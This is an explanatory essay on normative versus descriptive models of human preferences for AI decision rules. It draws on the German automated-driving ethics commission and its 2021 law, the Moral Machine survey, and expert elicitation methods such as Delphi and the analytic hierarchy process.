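# Normative and descriptive models of human preferences for AI policy, and who should supply their inputs

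## What normative and descriptive models of preferences are

Normative and descriptive models of human preferences are two ways to represent to an AI system which outcomes people favour. A normative model starts from what experts in ethics or law judge that people ought to want, while a descriptive model starts from what people say they want or show they want by their choices. Much of the debate between the two has concerned self-driving cars, and a single crash can illustrate how they differ.

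A self-driving car's brakes fail as an elderly woman crosses the road ahead of it and a child crosses in the next lane. Both have the right of way, and the car will hit one of them. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), an expert body appointed by the German transport minister, prohibited any distinction by age in unavoidable accidents. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) put dilemmas like this to millions of people online and found a strong preference for sparing the young. A car designed to follow the survey would hit the woman. Under the commission's rule, engineers would need some other default, such as staying in lane, because nothing but age distinguishes the two pedestrians.

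A *preference model* is an explicit or learned rule that uses the features of any two options to identify which one people prefer or should prefer. A *normative model* is a preference model whose inputs are expert judgements about what people ought to prefer. A *descriptive model* instead uses the preferences people actually have, usually as recorded in a survey. The labels indicate only where the inputs come from, so a normative model can still rest on bad ethics and a descriptive one on a bad sample.

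"AI policy" has two meanings in this debate. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, a policy is the system's way of behaving at a given time (Gabriel 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*). *Decision rule* is a clearer name for that. In politics, a policy is a law, regulation or official guideline, which can be called a *public rule*. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, by Awad, Anderson and colleagues, proposes using machine learning to extract principles from the public's answers to short described cases, then using those principles both as policy statements and as rules for autonomous systems. But public rules and decision rules don't always cover the same things. The German guidelines restrict the car's decision rule by excluding age, but they also ask for records of whether the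 driver or the system was in control, which has no bearing on whom the car hits. And a manufacturer has to write some decision rule even where no public rule exists.

Neither a normative nor a descriptive model of preferences is a policy until somebody adopts it as one. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with text surveys, argues that dilemma studies can inform the debate and provide initial values for formal decision models, but are not a blueprint for designing a car.

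### Features, weights and aggregation

A model needs three inputs to reach a verdict about a crash. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes them as steps: identify the reasons that bear on the decision, measure how strong each reason is, and aggregate the reasons into a verdict on what the system may, must or must not do. In a preference model, the reasons appear as *features* and their strengths as *weights*.

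With one woman and one child, the choice of features does all the work, because age is the only difference between them. Suppose that a second elderly woman walks beside the first. Now the number of lives favours the women and youth favours the child, so the model needs weights. The simplest way to combine them is a sum:

score of an option = (weight of youth × 1 if the option spares the child, × 0 if not) + (weight of a life × extra lives saved)

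As an invented example, a designer might give youth a weight of 3 and each extra life a weight of 2. Sparing the child then scores 3 and sparing the two women scores 2, so the car spares the child. With a third woman, the women's side scores 4 and the car spares the women. Instead of adding weights, the designer can rank the features so that age matters only when both sides have the same number of people. The car then spares even two women over the child. A designer can also put a feature off limits whatever its weight, as the commission did with age. This is a *constraint*, a limit that no weight or majority may override.

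*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) gives an example in which the last step changes the result even though the facts stay the same. A content-moderation system has to decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from a news post. The picture shows a naked child, which favours removal, but it is also in the public domain and a historical document, which both favour leaving it up. If the system counts favourable features, leaving it up wins by two to one. If the system looks only at the feature it treats as decisive for each option, the options can tie. If any unfavourable feature acts as a veto, neither option is permissible. Even when the system has scored the options, somebody has to set the threshold a score must meet for an option to be permissible.

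Different groups can supply these inputs. In the crash example, lawyers could settle the features (lives count, age does not), a survey could set how much it matters that a pedestrian crossed on red, and a legislature could decide whether saving more lives outranks everything else. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* uses ethical theories to select the features and the public's Moral Machine answers to supply the choices. It leaves out gender, fitness and social status because the theories it studies draw no distinctions on those grounds.

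Steingrüber and Baum describe other ways to divide the work between experts and the public. Experts could handle some kinds of situation and the public the rest, or both could work on the same step, with members of the public naming the reasons they think relevant and experts adding missing ones or vetoing some. The car's user could also supply inputs. Prospective users may want a car that protects themselves and their families, and *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* raises the question of whether anything could justify such partiality. Choosing between experts and the public therefore involves several questions, and a person can consistently answer "experts" to one and "the public" to another.

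### Preferences, judgements and how to get at them

What a person wants (a preference) can conflict with what they think is right (a judgement). *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* cites a finding by Bonnefon and colleagues that people thought it more morally acceptable for a car to endanger fewer lives, even at its occupants' expense, but would rather buy a car that protects its occupants. A car designed to follow people's judgements may therefore sacrifice its owner, unlike one designed to follow their preferences.

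Surveys can blur this distinction. On screen, Moral Machine users were asked what the self-driving car *should* do, which sounds like a request for a judgement. But Awad and colleagues describe users as clicking on the outcome they "find preferable", and call the results moral preferences. Each click can be read as a judgement or a preference, so it is unclear which of the two a descriptive model trained on such clicks predicts.

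Preferences also differ in how researchers learn about them. *Stated* preferences are the ones people report when asked, while *revealed* preferences are the ones researchers infer from behaviour. AI researchers can infer revealed preferences using inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from observed behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Crash dilemmas provide very little data for this. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who die cannot report whether they faced a dilemma, and survivors may not have realised they were in one. This probably partly explains why researchers rely so heavily on hypothetical cases.

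*Considered* preferences are the ones people would hold if they had the relevant facts, time to reflect and no evident bias. They are close to what Gabriel calls ideal preferences, which he distinguishes from revealed preferences, interests and values. Someone who clicks to spare the child rather than the old person has stated a preference, but a survey that leaves no time for discussion cannot show whether they would still hold it after an hour's argument about the equal claims of the old.

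### Why neither source settles what ought to be done

Even if a perfect survey, with a representative sample, honest answers and plenty of time to think, found that most respondents want cars to spare the child, it would not follow that cars ought to do so. That inference needs another premise, roughly that cars ought to do what most people want in a crash, which is itself a claim about what ought to be done. Surveying people about this premise doesn't help, because drawing a conclusion about what cars ought to do from the result would require the same premise.

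Gabriel presents this as the distinction between facts and values. We can't work out what we ought to do only by studying what people do or believe, because people could be mistaken. He concludes that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's choices, although he allows that there may be good reasons to train systems to understand human values better.

Awad and colleagues write that policymakers need not go along with the public on sparing children. They still see a reason to ask the public, because even if ethicists agreed on how self-driving cars should behave, their work would be useless if citizens disagreed and refused to have the cars on their roads. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that self-driving cars are worth adopting, a normative premise that doesn't come from the data. It also treats public opinion as a possible obstacle to good policy, which is a weaker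 role than deciding what the policy should be.

Lima and Cha (2021), in *Descriptive AI Ethics*, give the public a larger role, as an essential stakeholder whose opinion policymakers should weigh against those of everyone else involved. They propose a loop between the two kinds of research, in which philosophers raise questions and hypotheses, researchers investigate them with surveys, and philosophers use the results in their next round of argument. The findings are still inputs to the argument about what ought to be done. Lima and Cha also warn against modelling people's moral judgements mathematically as if they were objective truths, since such a model may reinforce discrimination.

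Experts face a version of the same difficulty. The commission's prohibition of distinctions by age is also a fact about what some people, in this case fourteen, concluded. Gabriel asks who the moral expert is from whom a system should learn, and Steingrüber and Baum explain why the question has no safe answer. Reasonable people disagree, and rival theories differ, about which reasons count and how much, which Steingrüber and Baum call normative uncertainty. People also disagree more fundamentally about whether a correct answer exists and how anyone would come to know it. Experts would be justified in imposing their constraint if they could show that it was objectively correct, but they can't, so they can offer only a judgement.

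Experts usually give reasons for their "ought". The commission defended its refusal to trade one life against another by calling the individual "sacrosanct", so a reader who rejects that premise knows exactly where they disagree. A percentage reported without reasons is harder to argue with in this way. Any authority an expert's "ought" has seems to come from the argument behind it, and without that argument it is close to a survey of very few people.

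### Combining reasons and combining people

Baum and Slavkovik distinguish two kinds of aggregation. *Moral aggregation* combines the morally relevant factors in a situation, such as consequences, duties and rights, into one evaluation. A designer working alone would still have to do this, for example when weighing the child's youth against the second woman's life. *Social aggregation* combines different people's divergent judgements or preferences, such as a thousand people's verdicts on that crash, into one.

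A designer who surveys people needs both, and the order can change the result. Suppose three people consider whether the car should spare the child or the two women. Two of them give youth a weight of 3 and an extra life a weight of 2, while the third gives youth 0 and an extra life 5. If each person reaches a verdict and the majority rules, the car spares the child by two votes to one. If the designer averages the same weights first, youth gets 2, an extra life gets 3, and the car spares the women.

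Baum and Slavkovik associate moral aggregation with machine ethics, the field that tries to equip systems with explicit moral reasoning. Social aggregation is more typical of AI alignment research, where systems commonly learn norms from human feedback. They argue that social aggregation also involves moral choices, often hidden ones, even though it can seem to avoid moral philosophy because the system only has to reflect what people collectively want. Somebody still decides who has standing, how to elicit and weigh their views, and which procedure to use.

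Choosing a procedure also requires a trade-off. Baum and Slavkovik cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet three attractive conditions at once: the group prefers whatever everyone prefers, its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person dictates the outcome. The theorem applies only when there are at least three options, such as when a car can take either of two lanes or steer into a wall.

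Their argument shows that social aggregation involves moral choices, but not that those choices are as hard as the ones they replace. For example, people who will never agree on how to weigh a child against two old women may well agree to give everybody one vote.

### Top-down and bottom-up

Machine ethics had a related distinction long before the argument over crash surveys. In 2005, *Artificial Morality*, by Allen, Smit and Wallach, sorted strategies for building moral machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. Top-down approaches try to program ethical theories directly into robots, bottom-up approaches use artificial evolution or machine learning, and hybrids do some of each, according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Moral Machines*, a later book by Wallach and Allen.

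Steingrüber and Baum use "top-down" and "bottom-up" to describe who decides what the rule is, whereas the older distinction concerns how the rule gets into the machine. Their top-down approaches, which they call *epistocratic*, consult normative theories or defer to experts. Their bottom-up approaches, which they call *democratic*, let the people whom the system affects determine its constraints. A learning system trained on ethicists' verdicts about the crash is therefore bottom-up in the older sense but epistocratic in theirs. A list of crash rules that citizens adopt by referendum and engineers then code by hand is top-down in the older sense but democratic in theirs. Surveying people is not enough to make an approach democratic, because somebody who answers an online dilemma may have no say in what a carmaker does with the answer. Steingrüber and Baum's examples of procedures that can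 be democratic are voting, deliberation and sortition (selection by lot).

They apply the same distinction to the methods developers use to train language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, and constitutional AI trains it on a written list of principles. Either experts or the public could supply the ratings or the principles, although the first method sounds democratic and the second sounds like the work of experts. An outsider who learns that a company trained its model on human ratings therefore learns very little about whose views the model reflects.

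## Building a model from expert ethical and legal judgement

To build a normative model, a designer has to choose the experts and their sources, collect the experts' judgements, settle disagreements and write the result in a form engineers can use. Each step can change the model's verdict on a crash. Criminal lawyers who start from constitutional case law will probably write different rules from economists who start from accident statistics. A panel that publishes only what all members accept will leave more questions open than a panel that votes.

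It also matters whether experts supply rules or weights. Rules, such as a ban on using pedestrians' ages, can leave other questions unanswered, but weights produce a verdict in every case where the features are present, including cases that nobody on the panel thought about.

A commission appointed by the German government wrote rules. A designer can also adopt judgements that legislatures and courts have already made, or use a structured procedure to get numbers from a panel. Experts sometimes label example cases for a program to learn from, and AI companies write principles for their own language models.

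### The German ethics commission

Germany's transport minister asked the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to develop ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Its chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other thirteen members included two more law professors, a retired federal prosecutor, a business ethicist, a specialist in technology assessment, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the German Automobile Club, the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. The "expert commission" therefore included both people with relevant training and people who mainly represented a group with an interest in the outcome.

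The commission first met on 30 September 2016 and split its work among five groups. Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer, chaired the group on unavoidable harm. The full commission met five times, took test drives in experimental cars, and in January 2017 heard outside speakers, including philosophers, data-protection and security officials, and a director of the carmakers' association. The commission mentions no public survey in describing its procedure. It published twenty rules in June 2017.

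The commission drew heavily on constitutional law for its crash rules. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court had struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so would reduce them to mere instruments. The commission acknowledged that lawyers and ethicists dispute this position but thought lawmakers should observe it.

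Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. In a preference model, this is a ranking in which no amount of property can outweigh an injury to a person. The commission saw a difficulty, since a car that rams a road tanker to avoid a pedestrian may cause an oil spill, and damage to the power grid could cut off a whole region. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would do the most good in most cases. It also ranked protecting highly developed animals above preventing simple property damage, as long as no person is at risk.

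Rule 9 covers crashes in which people will be hurt whatever the car does. It clearly bans any distinction based on "personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)", but it is much less clear about whether the car may take the number of victims into account. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another, then allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

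The commission reconciles these by considering when someone makes the decision. An engineer who writes the software long before a crash doesn't know who will be in it. If the software lowers the risk to every road user equally, then it was in the interests even of the people it later kills, before anyone could identify them. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who can't be identified in advance but lowers everyone's risk of infection. It rejects the inference that a car may sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several.

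This argument works only if the software lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, which is hard to achieve. A car that always spares the larger group helps people who walk in groups more than people who walk alone, and it might even make the latter worse off.

The commission also considered emergencies in which several people are already in danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible. It thought the car might reasonably take the course that kills the fewest people, but its members could not agree and recommended further study. The car whose brakes fail in front of one child and two elderly women seems to be in this kind of emergency. An engineer who follows rule 9 has to ignore the child's age, but can't determine from the rule whether to favor the two women because there are more of them.

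The rule is just as hard to apply when the car's own passengers are at risk. The commission describes a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. It holds that nobody may oblige the driver to die for others, so self-protection does not automatically come second. But rule 9 also forbids people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who don't, which protects the children.

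*An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) argues that the guidelines are specific where few people would object and inconclusive where many would. It quotes a later explanation of rule 9, which says that software may neither save the driver unconditionally nor put the driver last. The paper considers this vagueness understandable, because some members of the group will have to stand behind a result they disagree with whatever it decides, and because committing everyone to one side of a defensible disagreement is a large responsibility for a few experts.

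This account seems broadly right. However, Awad and colleagues also treat the ban on personal features as hard to argue with, and the Moral Machine's users would evidently dispute it, since they preferred to spare the young. The commission's firm rules are alike in that its members agreed on them.

In rule 8, the commission gave a more principled reason for leaving dilemmas open. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards from the particular circumstances, and the commission doubted that anyone could turn such judgements into general instructions written in advance. It suggested that an independent public agency should collect the lessons from real accidents.

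But the manufacturer still has to write some decision rule. If a commission leaves a dilemma open, engineers settle it, perhaps without noticing, when they choose how the car brakes and steers.

### From rule 9 to the 2021 Act

The federal government adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules on 23 August 2017, as the law firm Bird & Bird reported in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Part of rule 9 became binding almost four years later. In March 2021 the government sent parliament a bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), for vehicles that can drive themselves without a driver in approved areas. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires such a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

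- it aims to avoid and reduce damage;
- if it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority;
- if it must endanger one human life or another, it does not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The Act took effect in July 2021. Its third condition turns the commission's ban into a public rule that directly limits a car's decision rule. Section 1e omits the rest of rule 9, namely the prohibition on offsetting victims, the permission to reduce the number of injuries and the protection for people who do not create the risk. It also omits the commission's list of examples, so it bans weighting by "personal characteristics" without defining them.

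Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, regard these gaps as a serious weakness. Lütge had been a member of the commission. In one of their examples, a car must hit either a jaywalker or someone who is obeying the law. It is unclear whether obeying the law at a particular moment is a personal characteristic comparable to age or ethnicity. If it isn't, a manufacturer could lawfully program the car to hit the jaywalker.

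They also want a clear statement on whether a car may take the number of people into account. They think it plausible that the Act follows the commission and the constitutional court in ruling out offsetting lives, but developers can't rely on a reading that is only plausible. They think the public sector has to settle the matter, because companies lack the moral legitimacy to derive an answer from fundamental norms when ethics has no unambiguous answer.

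The ban still stood in late May 2026, when the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) completed *Autonomes Fahren* (2026). It applies to vehicles at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. These vehicles need no human supervision under set conditions and can bring themselves to a safe stop, but they may operate only in areas that the authorities have approved. The legal requirements for Level 3 cars, in which a driver has to take over on request, contain no similar ban.

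Few Level 3 or Level 4 vehicles are on German roads. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their Level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand. EU-wide approval of Level 4 vehicles covers only small series of up to 1,500 a year, although some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis in 2026. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from the ban about how expert judgement becomes law, but very little so far about how such a constraint works in traffic.

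### Law as a source of preferences

Legislatures and courts have been producing judgements for centuries, whereas a commission has to start from scratch. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy*, Nay and Daily (2022) propose using these existing judgements as data. They argue that nobody can specify in advance the right reward for every action an AI system could take in every situation, so the system has to learn what people value from examples that cover many situations. Democratic policy-making supplies such examples in the form of specific rules, flexible standards, guidelines and precedents. Nay and Daily hold that these already "synthesize citizens' preferences", so researchers should encode them in a form that AI systems can learn from.

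A designer could learn from the law how legislators deal with conflicts between groups and how judges apply general rules to awkward cases, which most surveys don't cover. The body of law also keeps growing. Nay and Daily estimate that the US federal government alone produces about a million pages of bills and regulations a year, which is why they favour machine learning over coding the law by hand.

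They separate the goal of comprehending policy from that of understanding it. A system *comprehends* policy if it performs well on new data for the kind of task it was trained on, such as spotting an unusual contract clause it has not seen before. It *understands* policy if it can also handle a new kind of task with little further training. For example, a system trained only on law from before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would show understanding if it could read the GDPR and correctly judge whether a company's privacy policy complied.

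Their own demonstration concerns comprehension. They built a system that reads bills in the US Congress and predicts which listed companies each bill would affect, whether it would help or hurt them, how significant the effect would be and how likely the bill is to pass. They trained and validated its four component models on more than a million labels. To test the predictions, they simulated portfolios of companies that the system predicted would gain or lose from each party's bills, and compared the returns with the market's changing expectations about the 2016 election.

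Even a perfect result on this test would not prove their main claim. A system could learn enough about a bill's effects to tell which companies it would enrich without learning what citizens wanted or why the bill deserved to pass. Nay and Daily acknowledge a related limit in a footnote, where they write that public policy leaves out many important human values and that democratic policy-making is imperfect, though possibly the best approach available.

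Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, focuses more on how lawyers reason than on what the law contains. He starts with a judge who, given a new case, looks up the relevant statutes, studies how earlier courts decided similar cases, and extends the pattern. When precedent supports several extensions equally well, the judge has to choose among them on grounds such as justice or policy. Caputo sees the same structure in a language model, which extends patterns in its training data as the judge extends precedent. Alignment supplies the values for choosing among the plausible continuations.

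Caputo uses two legal theories to compare legal reasoning with AI alignment. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should interpret the law through the principles that best justify it, which Caputo connects with constitutional AI. Cass Sunstein describes legal reasoning as analogy from case to case, which resembles methods that align a model with a collection of decided examples. Sunstein also points out that people can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it. This probably helps explain how a bishop, a car executive and a consumer advocate could all accept a ban on age distinctions.

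Caputo's comparison gives designers a tested way of moving from general rules to particular cases, but they must still choose whose judgements to follow. Caputo himself asks whose values should guide a decision that the rules leave open. Judges also normally have to publish reasons, and a higher court can overturn their decisions. These checks matter for safety, and a model's developers would have to build something equivalent.

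Law does not fit neatly into either the normative or the descriptive category. Elected representatives pass statutes, so statutes have some claim to reflect what citizens want. But a statute is the result of bargaining over a whole package at a particular time, so it does not show what the majority thinks of any single clause. Trained judges then interpret the statute and sometimes overrule it. In the case of Germany's Aviation Security Act, parliament had accepted that the state might kill the passengers of a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, but the constitutional court ruled that it may never do so. A designer who wants to learn the law's preference about sacrificing a few people for many therefore has to decide which institution to follow. In Germany the court prevails because the constitution gives it that authority, so the resulting constraint is closer to an expert judgement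 than to a record of public opinion.

Law can also lag behind technology. In its 2021 bill, the German government pointed out that the EU's vehicle-approval regulation was still written on the assumption that every vehicle has a driver, so it contained no requirements for driverless ones. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who explained that this keeps happening because legislators don't know what situations will arise and haven't settled what they would want in those they can't foresee. Older law may help little even where it covers the right kind of event, because courts judge a driver's emergency decision after the fact, as noted in rule 8.

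A worse problem is that law can be unjust. Statutes once protected slavery and denied women the vote, and a system that used those statutes as its preference data would have learned to respect both. A designer can filter out unjust laws, but only by using a moral standard from outside the law, which somebody has to supply.

### Delphi rounds and the analytic hierarchy process

Commissions and statute books do not normally produce weights, so designers who need them can question experts in a more structured way. When members of a commission argue face to face, a senior or forceful colleague can sway the rest, and people may hesitate to abandon a position they have defended aloud. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, tries to avoid these problems. Panel members answer the same questions separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone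 a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind the unusual ones, and the members then revise or keep their answers. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing or the panel reaches an agreed limit.

In an invented example, a facilitator gives fourteen experts two goals for a car, saving more lives and favouring pedestrians who obey traffic law, and asks how many times as important the first is as the second. In the first round, the answers range from 1 to 9, with a median of 2. The expert who answered 9 explains that many people who cross on red are children who don't understand the signals. Several others find this persuasive, and in the second round the median rises to 3.

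The facilitator can't tell from the numbers alone whether the panel has learned something or some members disliked being outliers. Unlike a forecast, an answer of 3 can't be checked against later events, so the only available sign of success is agreement, which is weak evidence.

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, turns such answers into weights. Experts compare the features two at a time, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose they decide that saving more lives counts 3 times as much as traffic law and 5 times as much as not swerving, and that traffic law counts twice as much as not swerving. The designer enters these numbers in a grid, with the reverse comparisons as fractions, and calculates the geometric mean of each row, which is the cube root of the product of its three entries.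 Dividing each mean by their sum, about 3.80, gives weights that add up to 1.

| | Saving more lives | Traffic law | Not swerving | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving more lives | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Traffic law | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Not swerving | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Now suppose a car can stay in its lane and hit two people crossing on red, or swerve and hit one person crossing on green. Swerving scores 0.65 for saving more lives. Staying in lane scores 0.23 for favouring the law-abiding pedestrian and 0.12 for avoiding a swerve, a total of 0.35, so the car swerves.

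The method checks whether the experts' answers are consistent with each other. If lives count 3 times as much as traffic law, and traffic law counts twice as much as not swerving, then lives should count 6 times as much as not swerving, but the experts said 5. Saaty's consistency ratio measures the size of such mismatches, and users commonly ask for new answers when it exceeds 0.1. Here it is about 0.003, so the mismatch is trivial. The check can't detect answers that are consistent but wrong, such as consistently ranking not swerving above human life.

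Small changes in the experts' answers can also reverse a verdict. If they had said that saving more lives counts only 1.5 times as much as traffic law and twice as much as not swerving, its weight would fall to about 0.45. Staying in lane would then score 0.55, and the car would hit the two people. A designer should therefore test a range of plausible answers before relying on any single set of weights.

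The weights can also hide disagreement within the panel. Designers often combine experts' comparisons by taking their geometric mean. If one expert says that lives count 9 times as much as traffic law and another says that the two are equally important, the mean is √(9 × 1) = 3. Two experts who both answered 3 would produce the same result. The German commission reported that its members disagreed about numbers, but this procedure would have given the manufacturer a precise weight that perhaps none of them accepted.

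Some experts will object to the questions themselves. Someone who agrees with the constitutional court that nobody may offset one life against another believes that this kind of weighing is wrong. No number between 1 and 9 expresses that, because even a 9 would only mean that lives have a very high weight. The designer can put this objection into the model as a constraint, but has to decide to do so before asking anyone for weights. The designer also chooses the features. Age does not appear in the grid above, so the experts couldn't give it a weight or rule it out.

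### Conflicting theories and hand-picked experts

Experts can follow a sound procedure and still disagree because they hold different moral theories. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) illustrates this with Philippa Foot's trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians, who aim for the best overall consequences, require diverting it. Some deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong whatever their results, forbid it. Strict egalitarians should presumably flip a coin, which gives each of the six people a 50 per cent chance of survival.

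Utilitarians, Kantians and egalitarians all accept that people have equal moral standing, but they interpret it differently. Utilitarians count each person's happiness equally, Kantians respect a dignity that everyone shares, and egalitarians expose everyone to the same risk. A commission can therefore unanimously endorse a statement about equality and still disagree about what a self-driving car should do. More expertise won't necessarily help, since philosophers who have studied the trolley problem for years still disagree about it, and their intuitions are also biased.

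This gives whoever appoints the panel a great deal of influence. Savulescu and colleagues warn that policymakers may turn to the theories or supposed experts that match their existing views. A transport minister who wants cars to minimise deaths can appoint utilitarians, and one who wants a ban on offsetting lives can appoint constitutional lawyers. Either panel would report its judgement sincerely. A designer can likewise pick the country or court whose legal decisions suit the product.

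A membership list alone rarely shows whether someone chose a commission's members for their conclusions. The European Commission's later expert report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), had fourteen authors, including Jean-François Bonnefon, who had helped to run the Moral Machine. The German commission also had fourteen members, but none from that project. The difference might have affected how seriously each body took public opinion, but it is not evidence that anyone did this.

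An appointing body can reduce the risk by publishing its selection criteria in advance and by including people whose theories conflict. But a mixed panel will agree on less. If it works by consensus, it will tend to write vague passages like those in rule 9. If the designer instead averages its answers into weights, engineers will get definite numbers without seeing the dispute behind them. A panel of like-minded experts would give clearer guidance, but a critic could fairly say that the minister had settled the question by choosing the members.

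## Building a model from surveyed public opinion

To build a descriptive model, a designer surveys the public instead of a panel. The designer chooses whom to ask, writes short cases with varying features, collects people's choices, estimates how much weight they gave each feature, combines the results into one model, and uses it to predict what people would choose in cases they haven't seen.

### Choosing people and cases

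Ideally, a designer draws names at random from a list of the whole population, so that everyone has the same chance of selection. Online surveys rarely work this way. Survey companies usually recruit panels of volunteers and pick from them until the sample matches the population in age, gender and education. A website that anyone can visit gives the designer no control over who answers, and having more visitors doesn't fix that. If a site attracts mostly young men who like technology, ten million more visits will only make the estimate of their views more precise.

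The designer could ask these people how much each feature matters, but people who rate desirable principles one at a time will probably rate all of them highly, as Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) point out in *AI-Ethics by Design*. A *vignette experiment* avoids this by describing cases in which the respondent must choose between desirable outcomes, such as a crash where sparing more people means hitting someone who crossed legally.

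Asking about every possible case is impractical. Awad and colleagues calculate that combining a dozen preferences produces millions of scenarios. Designers therefore vary the features at random and show each respondent only a few cases. Across many respondents, the cases that spare a child and the cases that spare an old person will be about equally likely to involve jaywalkers, large groups or passengers, so any difference in how often people spare the two is due to age. Researchers call this method *conjoint analysis* because it measures the effects of several features from the same answers.

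The method can find weights only for the features the designer varied. The Moral Machine did not test whether users would favour their own ethnic group, their compatriots or members of their religion. Savulescu and colleagues think the public very likely has such preferences, because smaller studies of similar dilemmas have found that many people put compatriots before foreigners. A model trained on the Moral Machine's data has no weight for nationality because the survey did not cover it, so the missing weight is not evidence that people consider nationality irrelevant.

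### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is by far the largest survey of this kind. Awad and colleagues ran it as an online game in ten languages and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. By their count, over 2.3 million people took part.

In each case, a self-driving car can either stay on course or swerve, and someone dies either way. For example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Users clicked on one of the two outcomes. A session had 13 cases, after which users could answer questions about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion.

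The software generated cases to test nine preferences. Savulescu and colleagues list the results from strongest to weakest:

1. sparing humans over animals;
2. sparing more lives over fewer;
3. sparing the young over the elderly;
4. sparing people who obey the law over people who break it;
5. sparing people of high social status over people of low status;
6. sparing people of a healthy weight over people who are overweight;
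7. sparing women over men;
8. sparing pedestrians over passengers;
9. staying on course over swerving.

The German commission's rule 9 forbids a car to act on the third preference, and on several weaker ones.

Awad and colleagues measured the strength of each preference by its *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that people spare someone when one feature changes, averaged over all the combinations of the other features:

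AMCE of a feature = average over all other features of [P(spared, with the feature) − P(spared, without it)]

For age, the AMCE is 0.49, meaning that the probability of sparing young characters is 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing older ones. If each case pits a young group against an old one and exactly one group survives, users spared the young about 75 per cent of the time and the old about 25 per cent. Of the nine effects, the article gives a number only for this one. It shows the others as bars on a chart, two above 0.49 and six below.

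An AMCE depends on what the researchers compare. In a separate analysis, Awad and colleagues found that a lone girl was only 15 points more likely to survive than a lone adult man or woman. Much of the effect of 0.49 therefore probably comes from users' willingness to sacrifice the elderly, rather than from a special concern for children. A designer who took 0.49 as the value of being a child would protect children too much relative to working-age adults.

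The AMCE also mixes how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it, so a positive AMCE does not prove that a majority holds the preference. In an invented example, every case sets a group of young people against a group of old people. The groups are the same size in half of the cases, and each is larger in a quarter. Sixty respondents in a hundred always spare the larger group, and spare the old when the groups are equal, so they spare the young in a quarter of cases. The other forty always spare the young. The young therefore survive 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 100 = 55 per cent of the time and the old 45 per cent, which gives youth an AMCE of +0.10. Yet when only age differs, 60 per cent of respondents would spare the old.

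### Differences between countries

Averages over the whole world can also hide differences between countries. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues put the nine AMCEs on a common scale and grouped the countries whose results looked most alike. They found three clusters:

- a Western cluster of North America and many European countries;
- an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
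- a Southern cluster of Latin American countries, together with France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. All three clusters showed about the same moderate preference for people who cross legally and the same weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

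These differences can change what a car does. Savulescu and colleagues observe that in the Eastern cluster, the preference for sparing the young was weaker than the preference for sparing the lawful. Suppose a car must hit either a young jaywalker or an old man who is crossing legally. A car using the worldwide weights would probably spare the jaywalker, while one using the Eastern weights would probably spare the old man. A carmaker that sells in both Tokyo and Toronto has to decide which population its model should represent, and the survey results don't determine the answer.

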